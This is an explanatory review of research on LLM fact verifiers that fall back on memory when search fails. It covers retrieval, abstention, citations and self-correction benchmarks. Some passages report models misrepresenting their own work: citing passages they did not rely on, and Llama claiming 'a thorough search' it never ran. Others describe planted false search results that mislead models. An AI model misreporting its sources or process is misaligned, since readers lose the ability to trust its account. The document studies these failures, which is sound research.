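| Claude Opus 4.8, AVeriTeC | 81.0 | 38.1 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ClimateCheck | 69.1 | 60.0 | 70.9 |

On AVeriTeC, bad evidence seems to have harmed the 2026 model's performance more than the 2023 model's. Opus 4.8 judged 51 of the 63 claims correctly with no evidence, but only 24 with the retrieved passages. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, and the score with the right evidence supports their conclusion.

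The passages may have led the model to wrong verdicts, which would explain the drop. Or the model may have treated them as useless and answered "not enough evidence", a label that this prompt did offer. That answer would be sensible, but it would usually count as an error, because most AVeriTeC claims are labelled "supported" or "refuted" based on evidence that the search failed to find. The published scores don't show which labels the model chose. If it mostly abstained, the low accuracy reflects desirable caution, and the 81.0% with no evidence is the worrying figure, because in that condition the model gave many verdicts with nothing to support them.

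When Opus 4.8 could request a second round of search results, its accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 38.1% to 47.6%. It requested a second round for about a quarter of the claims in that dataset. On ClimateCheck, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, a difference of two claims.

Bad evidence can do little harm if the model knew little to begin with. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) tested a language model on biomedical claims. The model scored 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with text retrieved from the PubMed database and 0.648 with reference evidence. It could use good evidence, but the search rarely supplied it.

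The question-answering test by Chandradevan and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison for the newest models. When the tool returned a notice that the search had failed instead of irrelevant passages, Opus 5.5's right answers rose from 42% to 46% on Natural Questions and from 41% to 43% on HotpotQA. Sonnet 5.5 gained one or two points. Irrelevant text now seems to lower a strong model's accuracy by a few points, far less than it lowered ChatGPT's, at least in question answering. It is still a problem across the models as a whole, since 65% of the wrong answers given after irrelevant passages copied a phrase from those passages.

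One remedy is to discard useless passages and return nothing if none remain. This was tested with a language model that judged each passage. In the runs with Qwen3 8B, the filter withheld every passage at least once for 61% of the unanswerable Natural Questions, but also for 28% of the answerable ones. A strict filter therefore sometimes returns nothing even when the search engine has found the relevant page.

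Search results that state a wrong answer mislead models much more than irrelevant results do. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, rewrote live search results to give a plausible but false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. On average, 14 models repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they did not search, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, when given the altered results. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8, abandoned between 33% and 40% of their originally correct answers.

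Cruder changes misled the models less often. When the altered results gave nonsensical answers, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the average rate fell to 12.6%. Guan and colleagues found the same weakness in 2023, when a single made-up sentence contradicting the truth cut ChatGPT's accuracy on FEVER to 24.0%.

These experiments suggest that a strong model answers from memory when the search results don't contain an answer, but often accepts the results when they contradict its memory. This combination is a problem for fact verification because the verifier relies on memory for obscure claims, where memory is least reliable, while its memory of familiar claims gives limited protection against planted false pages.

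### When the evidence is there but the model ignores it

A model can also answer from memory when search finds relevant passages. If the passages agree with what it learned in training, readers can't tell from the answer which one it used. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) separates the two by making the passages contradict what the model learned.

Suppose a passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and a model answers "1932" and cites the passage. The researchers change 1932 to 1958 everywhere in the retrieved passages, including their titles, and ask the question again. If the model answers 1958, it relied on the passages, whereas if it still answers 1932, it relied on memory. They discard cases where the answer contains neither year and exclude questions that mention the original year.

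Across the six open models tested, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, with Qwen2.5 14B at 13.3%. The share also depended on how far the false year was from the true one. For Qwen2.5 14B, it was 8.5% when the false year was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. An early version of the test left the titles unedited, so a passage that now gave 2029 could still appear under the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

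Answers from memory came with citations as often as the other answers did. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of answers from memory cited a passage. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the value given, because the researchers had removed it. In normal use, the passage would probably have contained the value and the citation would have looked correct. But it would still have misled the reader about where the answer came from, and the model would have given the same answer if the passage had contained a correction.

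Developers often check citations with an entailment checker, a model that estimates whether a passage implies a statement. These checkers could not identify which answers came from memory, with a ROC-AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six models. Abbas and colleagues argue that this failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, and a check for agreement will pass it.

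That argument is right for ordinary passages, where memory and text agree and the checker has nothing to catch. It doesn't fully explain the test result, because the cited passage gave a different year from the answer, and a good checker should have caught the mismatch. The checker used in the test gave answers from memory a higher average support score (0.33) than answers taken from the passages (0.21). So these checkers also miss a changed date, though better ones might not. Even a perfect checker couldn't show whether the model had used a passage that happened to agree with its memory.

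The best detectors compared how strongly the model favoured a value with and without the passages. They reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.79, but more than half of the answers they flagged were false alarms. They mainly detect whether the model could produce the value without the passages, rather than whether it relied on memory for its answer. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the value without them in 220 cases, but in 191 of those its answer still followed the altered text.

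In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave a more useful answer, which included both the year in the passage and the year it had learned in training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. A verifier that did this consistently would let the reader see the conflict. The smaller models almost never did it. The study covers only questions with numerical answers and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so we don't know how often current frontier models would do it.

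*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests fact verification directly and removes evidence instead of changing it. The verifier reads a claim with a set of sentences, gives a verdict and lists the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, four times over. Every claim has a reference label of "supported" or "refuted", so an answer of "not enough information" counts as wrong. A verifier that depends on its evidence should therefore start out accurate and fall to zero accuracy once the evidence is gone.

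The table shows the results on FEVER. The last two columns give the remaining accuracy as a share of the initial accuracy. The last two rows are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with further training.

| Verifier | Initial accuracy | Left after one removal | Left after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
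| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama, standard training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama, trained to abstain | 96% | 1% | 0% |

These numbers do not justify Deng and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence they receive. A verdict that stays the same after the first removal may rest on another sentence that supports it equally well, and the researchers acknowledge that such duplicates may remain. By the fourth removal, two of the four off-the-shelf models had lost nearly all their accuracy. On three other datasets, covering scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, all four lost at least 92% of their accuracy, except Llama on the climate claims. The verdicts that persisted were mostly about the popular Wikipedia subjects in FEVER, which models remember best.

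The researchers also examined the models' internal states. As they removed sentences of evidence, Llama's state generally moved towards its state when it judged a claim with no evidence. This fits their account but only weakly supports it, because removing evidence makes a prompt more like one that never had any. Some movement in that direction would therefore be likely even if the model wasn't using its memory.

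The contrast between the last two rows is more convincing. Standard training used claims together with their evidence, and never included a case where the right answer was "not enough information". The resulting verifier was highly accurate, and it kept almost all of that accuracy when its evidence was removed, because it had learned to give a verdict whether or not it had grounds for one. It may have been drawing on memory, on leftover evidence or on clues in the wording of the claims, which Guan and colleagues note are strong in FEVER.

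The other version was trained on each claim twice, once with all its sentences and once without the supporting or refuting ones, and learned to answer "not enough information" the second time. Its accuracy on FEVER was within a point of the standard version's, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer it. It also tended to answer "not enough information" when evidence was removed from the three datasets it hadn't trained on, keeping at most 8% of its accuracy after one removal and none after four. Its initial accuracy on the climate claims was lower, at 75% compared with 84% for the standard version.

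## How accurate verifiers are from memory alone

When a search finds nothing, a verifier that falls back on memory can be no more accurate than it is without search. Researchers have measured verifiers' accuracy without search on many sets of claims, but a search could have settled nearly all of those claims. The results therefore probably overstate how well a verifier would judge something like the Aldersby repair bill.

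In an early test, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023, *FACTSCORE*) asked the chatbots InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (which searches the web) for biographies of 183 people. They split the biographies into single-fact claims and paid freelancers to check each one against Wikipedia. ChatGPT then judged the claims from memory, and again with passages from the person's Wikipedia page. Each figure is the percentage of claims that ChatGPT judged to be supported.

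| Author of the biographies | Human checkers | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |

From memory, ChatGPT endorsed 90.1% of the claims in its own biographies, although people found support in Wikipedia for only 58.3%. Even if it endorsed every supported claim, it must also have endorsed about three quarters of the unsupported ones. Some of those may be true but missing from Wikipedia. If they are all counted as false, f, the chance of endorsing a false claim, is at least roughly 0.76, slightly worse than the hypothetical 0.7 used earlier for a verifier that shares many of the chatbot's errors. ChatGPT did much better on FEVER's human-written claims, getting 82.0% right without evidence.

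ChatGPT's total for PerplexityAI was nearly right only because its mistakes cancelled out. Min and colleagues also computed an F1 score, which is high only if a verifier flags most of the unsupported claims and few of the others. From memory, ChatGPT scored 25.4 out of 100 on both PerplexityAI's biographies and its own. A program that flagged every claim would have scored 30.9 and 58.3, respectively. With Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT scored 65.8 and 80.2.

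A smaller model in the study endorsed the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

### Nine datasets without search

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) is a much broader test. It compares 18 methods of scoring a claim's truth, using three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini) and nearly 53,000 claims from nine datasets. Two of the datasets, AVeriTeC and X-Fact, contain real claims that fact-checkers examined, and X-Fact covers 25 languages. Others contain template sentences about cities and companies, or claims that language models wrote about famous and obscure subjects.

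The simplest method gives the model ten examples and asks for a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". A second version adds the top five Google snippets for the claim. A third method, INTRA, uses the model's internal states rather than its written answer. The researchers also asked GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, to judge the claims from memory.

The table gives ROC-AUC multiplied by 100, so 50 is equivalent to random guessing. In the first three rows, the average covers all three small models and the other columns cover only Llama.

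| Method | Average, nine datasets | AVeriTeC | X-Fact | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 72.0 | 62.9 | 51.9 | 73.8 |
| Asking with search results | 77.5 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 71.0 |
| INTRA | 73.3 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1 from memory | 84.0 | 76.7 | 62.8 | 81.8 |

If a verifier outputs only "TRUE" or "FALSE", its ROC-AUC is (s + 1 − f)/2, where s is the share of true claims it endorses and f is the share of false claims it endorses. The 72.0 for the small models would then mean that s is 0.44 higher than f, and GPT-4.1's 84.0 would mean a gap of 0.68. If both endorsed 90% of true claims, the small models would also endorse 46% of false claims, and GPT-4.1 would endorse 22%.

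Search raised Llama's average score by 3 points, and the whole gain came from the two datasets of real-world claims, AVeriTeC (11.5 points) and X-Fact (21.4 points). On the other seven datasets, search made no difference or lowered the score by up to 2.8 points. Many claims in those seven are like "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", which even a small model can judge from memory. The gain on real-world claims may be overstated, because the paper describes no rule for excluding fact-checking sites from the search results, and some snippets may have contained the published verdict.

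The benchmark doesn't select claims on which search failed. It also drops the AVeriTeC claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", so every remaining claim has a documented answer. The dataset of obscure subjects is closest to the claims a verifier would have to judge from memory after a failed search, since the study describes these subjects as missing from Wikipedia. GPT-4.1 scored fairly well on it, at 81.8. But Llama 3.1 70B labelled those claims by comparing them with documents, so somebody had written about every subject, and some of the labels may be wrong.

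### How INTRA reads a claim

INTRA passes the claim through the model once, as if the model had written it in reply to the instruction "Generate true statement". Each layer of the model computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). INTRA turns these hidden states into a score in three steps.

First, it combines the hidden states of all the tokens at a layer into one. It does this with a weighted average, where a learned vector θ determines how much each token counts:

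weight of token i at layer l = exp(θ · hₗ(i)) / sum of exp(θ · hₗ(k)) over all tokens k.

A simple classifier then turns each layer's combined state into a probability that the claim is true. Probabilities from different layers aren't directly comparable, because one layer may give mostly high values and another mostly low ones. INTRA therefore applies quantile normalisation, which puts them on a common scale, and takes a weighted sum:

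INTRA score = b + sum of βₗ × normalised probability from layer l.

The researchers fitted θ, the classifier weights, the layer weights βₗ and the constant b on training claims. They used one part of the claims to fit the token weights and the classifiers, and the rest to fit the final sum.

The sum covers only the middle third of the model's layers (11 to 22 in Llama), which gave an average ROC-AUC of 77.7. The earliest layers gave 65.3, the last layers 68.0 and layer 16 alone 74.4. INTRA took about 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.25 for asking the model directly and 0.95 for asking it with search results.

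INTRA's lead in accuracy is less convincing. All of its training claims came from one of the nine datasets, PopQA, and that dataset accounts for its higher average. On the other eight, the published scores average 71.7 for INTRA and 72.6 for asking the model outright. INTRA was ahead with Llama but behind with the other two models. The comparison may favour INTRA, since a graded score can rank claims more finely than a "TRUE" or "FALSE" answer can. These results don't show that a small model's internal states reveal more about unfamiliar kinds of claim than its answers do.

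### Rare subjects and other languages

PopQA measures each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. INTRA had the highest ROC-AUC in all five popularity groups. On the least popular subjects, asking the model directly whether a claim was true also did relatively well, while measures based on the probability the model assigns to a claim's wording failed.

INTRA's success there is encouraging, but it may not carry over to claims from other sources. The training and test claims covered different subjects, but all of them were Llama's own answers. If Llama tends to invent answers about unfamiliar subjects, a classifier can do well by treating unfamiliarity as a sign that a claim is false. That method would fail on a claim about Aldersby written by the parish clerk, which would probably be true even though the village is unfamiliar to the model.

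Results outside English were much worse. Llama scored 51.9 on X-Fact, close to random, and GPT-4.1 scored only 62.8. When asked directly, the small models also refused or similarly failed to judge up to 58% of non-English claims. The low scores may partly reflect local subject matter as well as language, but in both cases the models' memory is weak where there is probably less written coverage.

Only five of the languages had enough claims for separate analysis. The best method's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.59 for Portuguese to 0.71 for Romanian, and four different methods each came first in at least one language. Choosing the best method after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic. Choosing a method for each language would require labelled claims in each.

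### When the verifier doesn't know

A prompt that allows only "TRUE" or "FALSE" forces the model to guess when it has no relevant knowledge. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) let Llama 3.1 8B choose among the AVeriTeC dataset's four labels, including "not enough evidence". For each of 500 claims, the model wrote three questions, answered them from memory and then chose a label. It chose "not enough evidence" for 235 claims (47%). In a pipeline that supplied retrieved evidence, the same model chose that label for only 12 claims.

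The two set-ups agreed on 31.2% of the claims. When Llama answered "refuted" from memory, the pipeline agreed 81% of the time, but it called 67% of all the claims refuted, so fairly high agreement was likely anyway. It agreed with only 38% of Llama's "supported" verdicts, a figure inferred from the published results. This suggests that "supported" verdicts from memory may be unreliable, though the pipeline makes mistakes too, and Bakke and Heggelund don't report how accurate the verdicts from memory were.

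Llama's explanations could also mislead a reader. One claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Llama reasonably answered "not enough evidence", but its explanation included the phrase "After conducting a thorough search", although Llama had no search tool.

Other models abstain much less often. Bakke and Heggelund cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT 3.5, working from memory, withheld a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims. A designer therefore can't assume that offering an "unknown" label will make a verifier cautious.

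Without that label, a model may use "refuted" for claims it doesn't recognise. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models with no evidence and only two labels. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, two versions of Llama 3.1 had the same accuracy but made very different mistakes.

| Llama 3.1 on FEVEROUS, no evidence | 8B | 70B |
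|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 62% |
| True claims endorsed (s) | 55% | 34% |
| False claims rejected (1 − f) | 67% | 91% |
| Endorsements that were right | 60% | 78% |
| Rejections that were right | 63% | 58% |

The larger model's endorsements were fairly informative, but its rejections were only slightly better than chance. A designer could keep the endorsements and report the rejections as "unknown", which would lower coverage but remove most of the errors. This might not work for another dataset or model. About half of these claims were true, and endorsements would be right less often if a smaller share were true.

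Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, tested models with and without evidence on 300 claims based on DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini got 71.67% right from the claim alone and 84.33% when it also had the database's facts about the entities in the claim, a gain of 12.67 points. GPT-4.1 mini went from 74.67% to 84.00%, a gain of 9.33 points. The prompt with evidence also contained ten worked examples, which may account for some of the gain.

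The largest gains, 34 and 23 points, came on claims about whether an entity has a particular property at all. Evidence sometimes lowered accuracy. On claims made by swapping one name or value for another, GPT-4o mini scored 87% from memory and 80% with evidence. Across all 300 claims, evidence corrected 49 of GPT-4.1 mini's mistakes but led it to misjudge 21 claims it had gotten right from memory. The test included only claims with at least ten related facts in the database, so it provides little information about accuracy on subjects with almost no written record.

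### Facts that are new or have changed

A correct memory can become wrong when the world changes after training. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) collected 2,829 deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026. They then wrote requests for which the person would have been an obvious recommendation before the event. One asked which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to a book. Tony Hoare would have been a natural choice, but he died in March 2026.

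Phukan and colleagues first ran each request three times with search switched off, and kept only the requests where the model recommended the person every time. Answers from memory alone were therefore wrong on every request they kept. Because of this selection, the study can't measure how often memory is out of date. It does show that models can repeat an outdated fact very consistently, so asking a verifier the same question several times wouldn't expose the error.

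The researchers then gave eight frontier models web search. At high reasoning effort, nearly every set-up was right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether someone had died. When the request didn't mention the death, accuracy with the models' own search tools was lower by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. In a common set-up, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of the death-related requests at low effort and 23% at high effort.

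These were recommendations, not verdicts on claims. A fact verifier has an easier task with "Anne Hidalgo is mayor of Paris", because the claim states the fact to check. The risk is greater when a claim only implies the outdated fact, or when the verifier decides for itself whether to search. If it never searches, it gets no empty result to trigger an abstention rule, so it answers from memory.

Entirely new facts are a different problem, because the model has no old answer to repeat. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about financial facts, each dated by the month it became public. On facts from January to September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right when it had to choose one of four options without search. When allowed to answer "I don't know", it did so for 96.4% of the questions and got 98.4% of the rest right.

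GPT-6 Astra was very good at avoiding errors on new facts by abstaining, but it gave up nearly all its correct answers to do so. It answered about 3.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.8% when forced to choose and the 25% expected from random guessing. Other models in the test abstained less well. The questions also contained no false claim to accept or reject, so a verifier might be less cautious.

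### Closed-book tests of frontier models

A closed-book test asks factual questions without giving the model any documents. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a useful one because it penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Of the models tested in the paper, the best scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero.

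Scores have risen sharply since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which removed questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini's net score and error rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. When the models gave an answer, Gemini was right roughly 93% of the time and Claude 76%. When a verifier has to rely on memory, Gemini's lower error rate probably matters more than Claude's extra knowledge.

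Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. A low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero.

These results support using memory to answer questions about documented subjects, but they don't directly measure how accurately a model judges claims. Suppose the repair cost £31,000 and a model remembers £83,000. It would give the wrong cost when asked and reject a true claim of £31,000, but it would correctly reject a false claim of £38,000. Wrong memories therefore mostly make a verifier reject true claims. They make it accept a false claim only when the claim contains the same error. A closed-book test can't measure how often that happens, because the model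 never has to judge whether a false answer is true.

A verifier could make its task more like a closed-book test by turning the claim into a question, answering it and comparing its answer with the one in the claim. Min and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a small model, and it did worse than asking the model "True or False?". For the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model wrote the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and answered "Vice President". The claim and the answer were both correct, but the verifier rejected the claim because they didn't match. A stronger model might write better questions, but a question made from a claim can still have several right answers.

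### A large model without search or a small one with it

The best evidence for relying on memory comes from comparing models of different sizes. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 from memory, compared with 77.7 for Llama 3.1 8B with search results. GPT-4.1 also scored slightly higher on AVeriTeC, 76.7 to 74.4. On X-Fact, however, it scored 62.8 to Llama's 73.3, so even a much larger model's knowledge didn't make up for the lack of search on multilingual claims.

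Bernardelle and colleagues found a similar split. On ClimateFEVER, a dataset of climate claims, Llama 70B got 83% right from memory, while Llama 8B got 80% with the correct evidence. But about 72% of those claims have the same label, so always giving that label would come fairly close to both scores. On FEVEROUS, where the labels are balanced, Llama 70B got 62% from memory, well below Llama 8B's 76% with evidence.

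These comparisons show that using a larger model can improve accuracy more than adding search. But even Claude Opus 4.8 did better on AVeriTeC when given the right evidence than from memory, so a designer who uses a large model should still let it search.

When that search returns nothing, the verifier can either rely on the large model's memory or abstain. If GPT-4.1 makes errors equally often on true and false claims, its AVeriTeC score implies that it endorses about 77% of true claims (s) and 23% of false ones (f). If half the claims were true, 77% of those it endorsed would be true. If only a tenth were true, as with the claims that fact-checkers tend to pick, 27% would be. With its X-Fact score, these shares would be 63% when half the claims are true and 16% when a tenth are.

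These figures might be higher if models answered from memory only when highly confident, though they would then judge fewer claims. Without such a filter, accuracy is probably lower than these figures on claims that a search has failed to settle, because AVeriTeC and X-Fact contain claims that professional fact-checkers could resolve.

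## Whether models catch their own errors

In self-verification, a model checks claims that it, or another copy of it, produced. For example, if the search for the £38,000 repair bill finds nothing, the system might ask the chatbot that wrote the claim to check it from memory. Discussions of self-verification often treat three questions as one: whether a model can tell that its answer is wrong, whether it can replace the answer with a right one, and whether it judges its own claims less accurately than it judges another model's. A fact verifier only has to label claims, so it can be useful even if it can't correct them. If a model's only weakness as a verifier is leniency towards its own claims, the designer can use a different model to check them.

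### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a standard way to measure whether a model recognises its errors. The model first answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. They record the probability that the model assigns to option A, which they call P(True), rather than its written reply. If P(True) is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers that get 0.7 are right.

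The largest model in the study, with 52 billion parameters, could separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. On trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration.

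Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers. If its attempts at naming the third US president include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, the disagreement suggests that Monroe may have been a guess. That clue is missing when the model gives the same wrong answer all five times.

A model can also fail to use correct information because of what it has already written. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered before reasoning. When asked whether New Hampshire had ever had a senator who studied at the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale. In a new session, it correctly said that Hale had gone to Bowdoin College. The researchers call the false detail a snowballed hallucination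 because the model made it up to fit a wrong answer it had already given.

In new sessions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false details it had given earlier, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. GPT-4 did best on questions it could work out. It rejected 94% of its false flight connections, which it could check against a timetable in the prompt, and 93% of the false factors it had given for prime numbers. It rejected 74% of its false details about senators, which it had to check from memory. For example, it confirmed its false claim that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College and added that he graduated in 1917.

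Based on the senator questions, f, the chance of endorsing a false claim, is about 0.26. A verifier with that rate would be fairly good, but the estimate is probably too favourable. Zhang and colleagues asked about false details, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and they didn't measure how often GPT-4 rejected true ones.

The models also made errors on these questions that they could have avoided. When "Let's think step by step" was added to the prompt, both models answered all 500 senator questions correctly. Newer models often reason before they answer, so they probably make fewer errors of this kind. More of their remaining factual errors are likely to come from incorrect memory, and checking the same memory again won't catch many of those.

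### Repairing an answer

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for correcting a model's errors by asking it questions in a fresh context. The researchers used one model, Llama 65B, for all four steps of the method and gave it no search tool.

1. The model drafts an answer. A draft list of politicians born in New York might include Hillary Clinton.
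2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions, preferably without seeing the draft. Here the answer is Chicago.
4. It rewrites the draft using those answers, and drops Clinton from the list.

The researchers compared several versions of the third step. In one, the model could see its draft. In another, it answered each question in a separate prompt with the draft hidden. A third also hid the draft, then used another prompt to compare each answer with the draft. The table shows the results for biographies, which an automatic version of FActScore checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns are estimated from the first two.

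| Version | Facts per biography | Share supported | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Check with draft visible | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Check with draft hidden | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Draft hidden, then compared | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the unsupported facts and lost only about one in twenty of the supported ones. Most of this gain came from deleting errors rather than correcting them. The same was true of lists based on the Wikidata database, where the share of right names rose from 17% to 36% because wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68. Right names per list also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On a set of short factual questions, the method did find some new right answers, and the share of correct answers it recovered rose from 38% to 46%.

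The check works partly because its questions can be easier than the original one. Only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. Recalling where Clinton was born is easier than listing politicians born in New York. The Aldersby claim doesn't allow an easier question, because "What did the repairs cost?" is what the chatbot originally had to answer. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts but worse on more common ones.

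Verifiers usually receive the claim itself and answer true or false. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that when a model answered verification questions without seeing its draft, 22% of the items in its final lists were right if the questions were open and 19% if they were yes-or-no. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. The difference is small, and Min and colleagues found the reverse with a small model, so these results aren't strong evidence for either format.

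A model can do worse than its first attempt if it simply reviews its answer and tries again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the rows marked "correct answers used", the revisions stopped as soon as the model reached the right answer, as in earlier studies.

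| Model and procedure | School mathematics | Common-sense questions | HotpotQA from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5, after two reviews | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5, correct answers used | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49 |
| GPT-4, after two reviews | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43 |
| GPT-4, correct answers used | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59 |

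The gains in earlier studies therefore depended on information that a deployed system wouldn't have. The HotpotQA test is the closest to checking facts from memory, but it had only 100 questions, so GPT-4's drop there means six fewer correct answers.

It's easy to see why a review can hurt an accurate model. If a is the share of first answers that are right, w the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and r the share of right answers that it spoils, then

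change in accuracy = (1 − a)w − ar.

GPT-4 got 95.5% of the mathematics problems right before reviewing its answers, so a review would help only if the share of wrong answers it corrected was more than 21 times the share of right answers it made wrong. For GPT-3.5, which initially got 75.9% right, the ratio would need to be only about three.

A fact verifier can avoid much of this risk by withholding a doubtful claim instead of rewriting it. Chain-of-Verification mostly deleted claims, which may partly explain why it did better. It also asked the model about specific facts and could hide the draft from it, whereas Huang and colleagues asked for a general review of an answer the model could still see.

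Some designs also ask a model to imitate a search. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) proposes having the model simulate the fact-check from memory and produce a plausible source for each claim. The paper describes its experimental results as "fabricated", so it provides no evidence that the method works. A reader could easily mistake an invented citation for evidence that somebody had looked up.

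### Reasoning models

The models in these 2022 and 2023 studies were not reasoning models, which developers train to write out and revise long solutions before answering. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared both kinds. Earlier work, including a 2024 study by Kamoi and colleagues, had attributed failed self-correction to models being poor at detecting errors. Tsui asked whether a model that misses an error lacks the knowledge to correct it or has that knowledge but doesn't use it.

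The test puts the same error in two places. In one condition, the error appears in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the other, it appears in the user's message. In one example, a model left "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected in its own reply but corrected it when the user wrote it. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

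The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. After an error in its own reply, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised V3 to 90%, so it already had most of the ability to correct itself. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since examples from reasoning models often show a mistake being noticed and fixed, which ordinary training examples rarely do. Further training on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by 76%.

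This is encouraging for reasoning models, but it may not improve fact verification much. A pipeline normally puts the claim in the verifier's prompt, where it looks like someone else's statement even if the same model wrote it. The blind spot should therefore already be small, and the main problem is the verifier's lack of knowledge.

Tsui also tested models on mathematical and factual errors they had actually made. When these errors were presented as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models knew enough to fix at least that share, and possibly more, since they may have left some errors uncorrected for reasons other than missing knowledge.

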